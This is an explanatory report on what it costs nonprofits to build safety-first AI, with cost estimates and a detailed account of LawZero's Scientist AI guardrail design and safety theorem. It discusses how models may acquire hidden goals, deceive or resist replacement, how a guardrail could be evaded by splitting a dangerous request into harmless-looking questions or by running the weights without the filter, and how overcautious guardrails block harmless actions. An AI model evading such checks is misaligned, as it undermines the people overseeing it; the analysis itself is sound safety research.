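# Can Nonprofit Research Groups Build Competitive Safety-First AI Systems?

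## What a competitive AI system costs to build

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As of late 2026, a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build nearly all frontier models, using money from investors and customers. Charities, universities and publicly funded institutes also build AI models, but on far smaller budgets. Some of them want to build safety-first systems, whose designers prioritize safety over capability or speed in the basic design or training. Their ability to compete with companies, or at least to change what companies do, depends partly on money. Most of the money goes to compute, the processing needed to train and run a model.

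Compute comes from specialised chips, which developers own or rent. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) used for one hour. The research group Epoch AI counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common model. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and about 600,000 for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five laboratories it covers.

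### Pretraining, post-training and use

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers set by training the model. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model goes through enormous amounts of text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). After each prediction, software shifts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. Trillions of tokens later, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of answering.

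Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then adjust it to give answers people prefer. They also increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and software rewards the ones that succeed.

A safety group can avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from somebody else's pretrained model, but it then inherits whatever that pretraining put into the model. The San Francisco start-up Arcee used to work entirely on post-training other companies' models for business customers, as Data Phoenix reported. When it later pretrained a large model of its own, Trinity Large, it also released an early base version so that others could do their own alignment from a clean start, according to VentureBeat.

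Running a trained model, called inference, costs money each time someone uses it, so a popular model can cost more to run than to train.

### The price of a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and developers measure training runs by how many they use. For pretraining there is a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network for each token, so only their active parameters count.

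Suppose a group trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The run needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the run takes 2.25 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 6.25 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs $12.5 million.

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which comes to just under $700 million by the same calculation.

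| | 100 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 9 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPU-hours | 6.3 million | 347 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $12.5 million | $694 million |
| Time on 2,048 chips | about 4 months | about 19 years |
| Time on 1.7 million chips, if the work divided perfectly | under 4 hours | about 8 days |

The frontier figure agrees with a separate estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost figures up to July 2026, which count hardware wear and energy instead of a rental price. On that basis, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. But the largest known run may not be the largest, because companies publish little about their newest models. Nobody outside the companies can rule out a run five times the size of Grok 4's, which would cost about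 $3.5 billion at the same price.

The assumptions about chips matter as much as the size of the model. The worked example assumes that an H100 runs at 40% of its theoretical peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is optimistic for a less experienced team. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies that used a weaker version of the chip, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. With those numbers, the $12.5 million run would cost between about $11 million and $51 million. The paper assumes even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating attempts and work less efficiently.

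### Where a laboratory's money goes

The figures above cover the cost of one training run that works the first time. To find out what to run, developers first test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced the released version as the "final training run" and counts trial runs for it as experiments.

By this definition, the final training run is a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The pattern is similar at two much smaller companies whose accounts became public when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, which spent $141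 million over a year, and 12.3% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which spent $216 million.

If those ratios carried over to the worked example, a final run of $12.5 million would imply a total R&D compute budget of between $55 million and $130 million. A nonprofit might need less because it can learn from what others have already tried. Denain and Wu looked for this effect but found little evidence either way. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, for its video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to about 12%, although Denain and Wu call that a lower bound. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so the saving from being a follower is a plausible guess.

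Compute for research is only part of what an AI company spends. Epoch AI broke down the total spending of three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market listing documents for the other two.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
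| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (included above) | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

All three companies spent far more than they earned, and investors covered the difference. Their accounts have no separate line for data. The cost of generating synthetic text counts as R&D compute, and any data a company buys is presumably under "other".

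Inference is the expense a nonprofit can most easily avoid. It made up 28% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, and OpenAI split its compute that year about equally between R&D and serving users. If a group publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the people who download it pay to run it. But the group also gives up the income that a company would use to fund its next model.

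Staff are harder for a nonprofit to get. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Much of what the American companies pay is in shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that stock-based pay made up $1.1 billion of the $1.711 billion Anthropic spent on personnel in the third quarter of 2026.

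The same filing has the most recent figures on compute spending at a leading laboratory. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, nearly six times its personnel bill and 58% of its revenue. About half of the compute came under short-term commitments, for which the company says it pays significantly more than under its multi-year contracts. This matters for the $2 GPU-hour in the worked example because buyers who can commit for years get lower prices, and a group that depends on successive grants usually cannot make that commitment.

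Safety research takes a small share of a very large compute budget. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories disclose how they divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for one week of that month. Six per cent of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025 would be about $250 million. The week may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work. Still, a nonprofit that hopes to outspend the companies on safety alone would need roughly that much, and probably more by now.

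### Checking the sum against Arcee's Trinity

Arcee's Trinity Large is a useful test of these numbers because the press reported both its cost and its hardware. The model has 400 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for each token. VentureBeat reported that the cost was about $20 million and that pretraining took 33 days. Data Phoenix reported that Arcee used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and took six months in all.

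Running 2,048 chips for 33 days takes 1.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $3.2 million at $2 an hour. The B300 is a newer chip, about twice as fast as the generation before it, so $4 may be a fairer price, which would bring the cost to $6.5 million. At either price, the pretraining run accounts for a third of the reported cost or less. The rest presumably went on experiments, data, post-training and salaries. So the whole project cost three to six times as much as its final run, even though the company had strong reasons to limit spending.

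Using the rule to estimate GPU-hours from training tokens gives a second discrepancy. Arcee's early base version had seen 10 trillion tokens, which at 13 billion active parameters takes 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 540,000 GPU-hours at the rate in the worked example. The run continued past that point, but it would have had to reach about 30 trillion tokens to account for 1.6 million GPU-hours at that rate. More likely, each chip did less useful work than the example assumes. Trinity activates only 4 of its 256 "experts" for each token, and it is harder to keep chips busy with very sparse models. For budgeting, the rule's estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

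The $20 million run produced Trinity, which performed about as well on benchmark tests as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the Chinese model GLM-4.5, both from the year before. Trinity is a respectable general model, but some way from the frontier. Arcee built it with a team of 30 and just under $50 million in total capital, and its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, described the run as betting the company. Several nonprofits could raise $20 million, but few could afford to lose 40% of everything they had ever raised on one failed run.

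### Falling costs and rising spending

The cost of building a frontier AI system is rising, even though the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls every year.

Part of the fall comes from hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so the same training run costs about a third less after one year. Better methods and data also lower the cost, but their contribution is harder to measure. One indication is the price of using a model. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least threefold a year, though prices also reflect competition. Another indication is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, which came close to matching OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks a few months after o1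 appeared. *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Because chips get cheaper, the cost of these runs grows more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year. Total spending on compute has grown at a similar pace. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You compares Anthropic's $433 million in 2023 with an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion over the coming years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

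If a group spends a steady $10 million a year on its final training run, its models improve every year because the same money buys more chips and the methods get better. But the group still falls further behind the frontier. Its budget is 1.4% of the cost of a $700 million run, and if frontier costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, that share drops to 0.4% after one year and about 0.1% after two.

### How far open models trail

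Open-weight models are the best public evidence of how well developers with less compute keep up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures their lag in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

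The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap widened by a day each day after that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. An average is therefore more informative than the lag on any one day. On Epoch AI's index, the lag has averaged about four months since January 2026. Mozilla's own estimate of the average is similar, at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

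The true gap may be larger. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared performance across 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

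Cheaper chips cannot explain a lag of only four months. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the leading run of four months ago used nearly 60% of today's compute. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's resources has to make up most of that difference in some other way. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three. Inventing better methods does not obviously favour the poorer laboratory, since testing them takes compute. Copying published or rumoured methods helps, but the leader can copy the smaller laboratory's methods too. The most promising route is distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, which may cut the compute needed for broad ability several times over. Olmo 3, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, using a method that included distillation. The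 essay doubts that all three routes together make up for a tenfold disadvantage. A company can also prevent others from distilling its best models by not releasing them.

Moonshot AI and Amazon are companies with commercial budgets, so none of these lags measures what nonprofits can do. The companies chose to make their models free to download, and Meta, once the leading American publisher of open weights, has already wavered over whether to keep releasing them.

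### Three meanings of "competitive"

People who ask whether a nonprofit can build a competitive system may mean quite different things, and the costs differ by orders of magnitude.

A system can be competitive by matching the frontier, meaning it is about as capable as the best model the public can use. Building such a system requires a final training run costing $700 million or more, R&D compute worth several times that, and a budget that more than triples each year.

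A competitive system could also be one that stays a fixed time behind the frontier. On compute alone, a group one year behind needs a fifth of the leader's FLOP, and a group two years behind needs a twenty-fifth. If the leader's training run costs $700 million, the group's would cost $140 million or $28 million, not counting savings from better methods or the cost of experiments. These sums look much more attainable, but to stay two years behind, the group has to increase its spending at the same rate as the leader, so $28 million becomes nearly $100 million a year later.

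The third possibility is a system good enough for one job, such as a guardrail, a separate check that estimates whether another AI's proposed action is harmful and can block it. Narrow ability is cheaper to build than broad ability, as the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 illustrate. The original uses 37 billion active parameters and scores 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled version with 7 billion parameters scores nearly as high on MATH, at 92.8%, but almost a third lower on GPQA, at 49.1%. Commercial demand may produce such narrow models anyway. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, and that this will draw investment into efficient models for particular fields.

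Most single tasks require a fixed level of ability, so the cost of building a system that can do them falls every year. A guardrail may be an exception because it has to recognise harm in the actions of whatever model it checks. If stronger models take actions whose consequences are harder to foresee, guardrails will have to become more capable too, though how quickly is unknown. If a weak model can reliably check a much stronger one, a group with a budget like Arcee's could afford to build a guardrail. Otherwise, guardrail builders will face the same rising costs as anyone trying to stay a fixed distance behind the frontier.

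## LawZero and its design for an AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montréal in June 2025. Its researchers are designing Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. LawZero wants scientists to use it for forecasts and hypotheses, and developers to use it as a guardrail for AI agents. A group with modest funds might be able to afford a single-purpose system like a guardrail, but LawZero's version calls for training a new model from scratch, so LawZero would have to pay for pretraining.

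### From private gifts to government money

LawZero started with about 15 staff and US$30 million from donors. The Gates Foundation then gave a grant of undisclosed size for new benchmarks and algorithms, and the total raised passed US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's main technical paper, acknowledges other supporters, including Schmidt Futures, the Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving and the British research agency ARIA. Nvidia has donated computing power.

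Public funding took longer. The Logic reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that the Canadian government promised its backing before LawZero could say how much it was asking for. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that listed LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments had committed up to C$300 million.

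The promised funding of up to C$300 million is worth up to US$216 million at US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar, about six times what LawZero had raised from donors by the time of the Gates grant. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) describes the full C$300 million as secured, but LawZero's own wording allows for a smaller amount.

In return for funding from Germany and Canada, LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. The companies had already announced a $250 million campus and research hub with Mila, the Québec AI institute that Bengio founded and where LawZero began. If the governments commit the money over several years, LawZero could reserve chips on cheaper long-term contracts.

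According to Riehl, LawZero said it chose to be a nonprofit to avoid both market and government pressure. But if the whole commitment arrives, two governments will have supplied about 86% of its known funding. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the project as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". Nothing suggests that either government wants to direct the research, but a laboratory that gets most of its money from two governments has to worry about the next election in either place.

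### Facts, claims and probabilities

Bengio and colleagues think current training produces implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who want to survive and get their way. Post-training then rewards the model for answers that human evaluators like, so it learns to influence its readers. The researchers designed Scientist AI to remove both causes.

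The first step, contextualisation, changes the training data. Software labels direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems as facts. It labels almost everything else as a communication act, a record that somebody said something, with the speaker, place and date attached. For example, it puts "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" before a flat-earth website's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, so the record is true even though the claim is false.

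The boundary between factual statements and communication acts is unclear for scientific claims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the design, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. In the technical paper, scientific theories that people communicate count as communication acts, but the designers can give some scientific statements factual status and so decide what the system takes as given. The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, so this part of the design does not yet exist in published form.

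The second component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030. A language model also computes probabilities, but for which token comes next. If it is trained on enough flat-earth forums, it will give flat-earth sentences a high probability in that setting. The Predictor should give a high probability to the statement that a forum member wrote such a sentence, but a very low probability to the sentence being true.

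The training target is a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every candidate explanation of the world before any evidence comes in, and here the prior favours shorter explanations. Each explanation then gains or loses probability according to how well it accounts for the data. With P₀ for the prior and Dₙ for a dataset of n records, the target for a statement y in context x is

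Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The Predictor can still learn about the world from a record of who said what. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% probability of being true, and a careful journal would publish it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If the journal publishes it, the probability rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. If a website that would publish the claim 90% of the time whether or not it were true does so, the probability stays at 20%. Nobody has to label the website as unreliable, because the data include other false claims it has made.

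For this to work, the system has to treat the truth of the claim as a separate unknown. Whenever the data show that somebody asserted X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Statisticians call this kind of unknown a latent variable. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor these factual variables over imitation because one fact, such as a chemical's toxicity, can explain thousands of separate remarks. They list this as an assumption to test by experiment.

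### Keeping consequences out of training

An accurate predictor could still learn to steer events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who has to predict Brazil's World Cup result while playing for Brazil. He can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. A predictor whose forecasts move markets or voters can similarly help make its forecasts come true, and training that rewarded it for correct forecasts would teach it to do so.

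LawZero's design follows a rule called consequence-invariance, under which no part of the training signal may depend on what happens when someone uses the Predictor's answers. Training compares those answers with a fixed dataset. Developers may not reward the Predictor for good outcomes or choose among saved versions by how they performed after release. They may still ask the Predictor what effects its answers would have, since that is another prediction. They may also add consequences they later observe to the dataset for a new training run, as ordinary records.

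Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. If the future can be relabelled without changing the past or the prior probabilities, training must treat the relabelled future exactly like the original. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast affects its direction. A consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the number towards +5 must pull equally hard towards −5 on the other side of zero, so it cannot bring the number to +5 from every position. But it can bring the number back to zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real situation has, a question the researchers leave for later.

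Publishing a forecast can make it come true, and training cannot settle which forecast to publish when more than one would be correct. For example, if the published forecast is that a bank is safe, depositors stay and the bank survives, but if the forecast is that it will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In such cases the Scaffold, ordinary software around the Predictor, chooses which forecast to release by written criteria, such as which one has less expected harm. These criteria bring somebody's preference about the future into the system, but in code that people can read and audit.

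The neural network can give its first estimate directly, or take longer and use a second trained model, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, such as the steps of a proof or the possible causes of a symptom. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement, works out the answer given those statements, and averages the results over several sets of statements. The Explainer cannot make a statement likely just by proposing it. If its argument does not support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises that inconsistency. Human reviewers can also read the intermediate statements.

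### The toxin question

The same Predictor also serves as the guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld.

LawZero illustrates this with a user who enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe works. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to an event the designers have marked as harmful. That risk is far too high, so the Scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction".

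LawZero's example leaves out the baseline, and the formal rule depends on it. The technical paper measures risk in log-odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

logit(harm if released) − logit(harm if withheld) ≥ α

for some threshold α. If the chance of harm without the answer is 1%, the difference is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, which means that releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by 42. Any sensible threshold blocks it. Suppose instead that the user already has a good recipe and the chance of harm is 29% anyway. The difference falls to about 0.05, and most thresholds would let the answer through. The rule limits what the system adds to the danger, which is a reasonable way to assign responsibility but may surprise people who expect it never to help a poisoner.

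It also assumes that refusing to answer is the cautious choice. This is plausible when someone asks for a toxin recipe, but much less so when a doctor asks about an antidote, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. A patient attacker could also split the recipe into twenty harmless-looking questions, each below the threshold. The researchers must therefore also assume that the guardrail limits the total risk over a whole deployment as well as the risk of each answer.

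Because the guardrail is outside the Predictor, it is risky to publish the weights and let users pay to run the system. The Predictor does not filter its answers, so anyone with the weights could run it without the Scaffold, ask the toxin question and get 55%. LawZero would probably have to run the system itself or share it only with partners it trusts, and somebody would have to pay for the chips.

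### What the safety theorem proves

Training might produce a Predictor that quietly underestimates harm so that its guardrail lets dangerous things through. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of this.

Call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit the designers set. Now sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, a measure of how far they are from the target. Within each band some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors will be dangerous. R is the largest such fraction in any band, and C is the most that training can multiply the fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

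probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the reader grants the limit on C. The low probability depends on C and R being small, which they argue for but do not prove.

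The argument about R is that serious harm requires coordination. The example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction to allow this. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20000.

A neural network's mistakes are not independent. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery does no harm could make all 10,000 errors because of that one belief. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. In their appendix, they count the effective number of independent deviations a harm requires, and the argument weakens as that number falls. The argument is therefore strongest against elaborate plots, where the errors must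 differ from case to case and still fit together, and weaker against harm that comes from a single false belief, such as the one about flattery.

Measuring R would be difficult too. Untrained networks almost never have the low loss of a trained one, so a random sample of a few million would contain too few low-loss networks to count the dangerous ones among them. The researchers propose that red teams search for dangerous Predictors in narrow bands of loss. If the teams found many, that would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

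The argument that C is small rests on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards an outcome, it should not directly favour the few Predictors that cause a harmful one. It could still favour them by accident if some property that improves accuracy also happened to be more common among dangerous Predictors. The paper suggests checking whether measurements available during training can identify stand-ins for dangerous Predictors.

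Even when both numbers are small, the theorem covers only misalignment inside the Predictor. It leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or compute, deliberate misuse, adversarial inputs and agents that people may build on top of the Predictor. It also defines danger using the ideal posterior, which reflects only what the training data support. If the data contain no hint that a new chemical is poisonous, a perfect Predictor will miss the danger, and the theorem's definition will not count that error as dangerous.

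### Accuracy only in the limit

The design is useful only if the Predictor is accurate as well as safe, since a Predictor that returned 50% for everything would satisfy consequence-invariance perfectly. Bengio and colleagues analyze accuracy as data and compute grow without limit. They assume that training then brings the Predictor close to the ideal posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask. From this they prove that it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be confident when the posterior is not.

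It is not yet known how close a Predictor can get for US$10 million or US$100 million. The researchers claim that the design loses no expressive power in principle, and that a good Predictor with the same architecture, data and compute as a standard language model should retain the information needed to predict the next token. They call this an engineering requirement and do not test it. If they are right, LawZero gives up little capability for safety. If contextualised data turn out to be harder to learn from, its Predictor could perform worse than an ordinary model that cost the same, and LawZero has no spare budget to close the gap.

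More than a year after its launch, LawZero had published a detailed theory of its system but no measurement of how well it works. The papers on its research page include no test of a working Predictor. One of them reports experiments on whether language models can detect when someone disturbs their internal activity. Open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could all easily detect and locate the disturbance. This result bears on whether a model might recognise that it is in training, but it doesn't measure Scientist AI's performance.

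### Starting from somebody else's weights

The cheapest way to build a prototype would be to retrain an open-weight model such as Olmo, whose training data researchers can inspect.

The Scientist AI design rules out building the real system from an existing open model. It requires the Predictor to train only on contextualised data, and every existing open model was trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary human text. The theorem also depends on the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous at initialisation. The argument that this fraction is small assumes a random network, which is very unlikely to contain a complicated plan. A pretrained language model has already learned how people deceive each other and why they resist being replaced, which is material LawZero wants to keep out. Retraining might remove those habits, but the theorem would no longer give much reason to expect it.

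Bengio and colleagues do allow for the cheaper route as an experiment. Researchers could fine-tune a pretrained model on contextualised data with the new objective, then compare its safety and reasoning with the original's. LawZero could easily afford this even without the government money. A clear improvement would be the first real evidence for the approach, and companies could apply the method to models they already have. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because defenders of the approach could attribute it to the pretrained model's weights.

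The experiment may matter more to other nonprofits than the full design. If a retrained model keeps most of the benefit, any group with a few million dollars can build on it, but if the benefit depends on clean pretraining, only groups that can pay for a large pretraining run can get it.

### Predictors in a market for agents

Customers increasingly pay for AI that carries out tasks, but a Predictor only answers questions. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems limited to giving information will lose to systems that act. He reasoned that a person who has to read each answer and carry it out becomes a bottleneck, so a competitor who removes that person wins. He also argued that agents become better even at answering questions, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use their computation.

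LawZero answers the economic point by making the agent a separate part. A Scaffold can call an untrusted agent, have the Predictor estimate the harm from each action the agent proposes, and block the harmful ones. The checks limit how fast the combined system can act. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system may be agentic as a whole, and they leave its safety to future work.

Branwen's point about learning is harder to answer. The Explainer selects which statements to consider, so the design includes a limited form of choosing how to spend computation. However, developers now get much of their progress on agent tasks from reinforcement learning, and consequence-invariance rules out training the Predictor that way on the results of its deployed answers. The Predictor can still learn from records of other people's experiments and from the output of programs, but an agent that practises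 the tasks will probably become better at them. LawZero therefore depends on someone else to supply a capable agent, most likely one of the companies it wants to make safer.

That leaves the Predictor to compete as a judge, where false alarms matter as much as missed dangers. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, 87% of tasks will have at least one wrong block. At 0.1%, the share falls to 18%. An honest Predictor with too little knowledge will often give uncertain predictions, and a cautious Scaffold blocks actions when the prediction is uncertain. Companies would soon turn off such a guardrail. The theorem doesn't solve this problem because it covers only whether the Predictor conspires, not whether it understands what a stronger agent is doing.

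Checking also takes compute. If the Explainer proposes ten sets of five statements, the Predictor has to evaluate about 60 statements to produce one probability. Judging an action takes two probabilities, one for acting and one for refraining, so each action would need around 120 evaluations. The system could use quick estimates for routine actions and save the slow method for doubtful ones, but checking would still add noticeably to the bill of the agent's owner.

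### What half the commitment would buy

If LawZero receives the full C$300 million and spends half on compute, it would have US$108 million for compute, enough for 54 million GPU-hours at $2 each. At the rate in the earlier worked example, that would provide about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

If LawZero put all of it into one training run, that run would be about a sixth the size of Grok 4's, the largest with a public estimate. Assuming the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a run of LawZero's size would have been the largest in the world about 14 months before Grok 4 appeared in July 2025. The largest runs of late 2026 may well be several times bigger than Grok 4's.

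LawZero's method is untested and would need debugging, so much of the compute would go to experiments. If its final training run took the same share of research compute as those of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (9.6% to 22.6%), it would use between 7 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly two to four times as much as DeepSeek-R1.

| | FLOP | Share of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C$300 million on one run | 8 × 10^25 | 16% |
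| Same money, 22.6% on the final run | 2 × 10^25 | 3.5% |
| Same money, 9.6% on the final run | 7 × 10^24 | 1.5% |

Contextualisation requires compute that other developers do not have to spend. Nobody has said what software would do it, but a language model is the obvious candidate. A model with 10 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. Reading 15 trillion tokens and writing out as many would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 7% of the training run in the earlier example. A model ten times larger would need two-thirds as much compute as that run. An ordinary language model, which LawZero suspects of having hidden goals, would also be preparing all the data for a system that is supposed to have none.

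Over three years, 54 million GPU-hours would keep about 2,050 H100 chips running continuously. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 800 times as many. LawZero can afford a serious test of its idea at a scale where useful abilities appear. It cannot afford to repeat the test every year with computing power growing as fast as it does at the frontier, so if the first large Predictor does well, a better-funded organization will have to build the next one.

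### Recruiting from the companies

LawZero also needs people who know how to train large models, and most of them work for its richer rivals. Its team so far has strong ties to academia. Ten of the technical paper's 16 authors list LawZero as an affiliation, and the others come from universities and research groups such as Arb Research. According to Riehl, many of LawZero's researchers have links to Mila.

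In October 2026, after several researchers at leading AI companies had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He has an obvious interest, since people who leave might join LawZero. Following his advice could also make AI less safe, because a researcher who leaves can no longer work on the most capable models before release and may be replaced by someone who worries less. But a few dozen experienced engineers would make far more difference to LawZero's prospects than to those of a company with thousands of staff.

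The money would fund a team of reasonable size. A hundred researchers at US$350,000 a year, about what OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists, would cost US$35 million a year, equal to the total LawZero had raised from donors by the time of the Gates grant. The half of the government commitment not spent on compute would pay them for three years, with nothing left for offices or support staff. At US$150,000 each, it would pay them for seven years.

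### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

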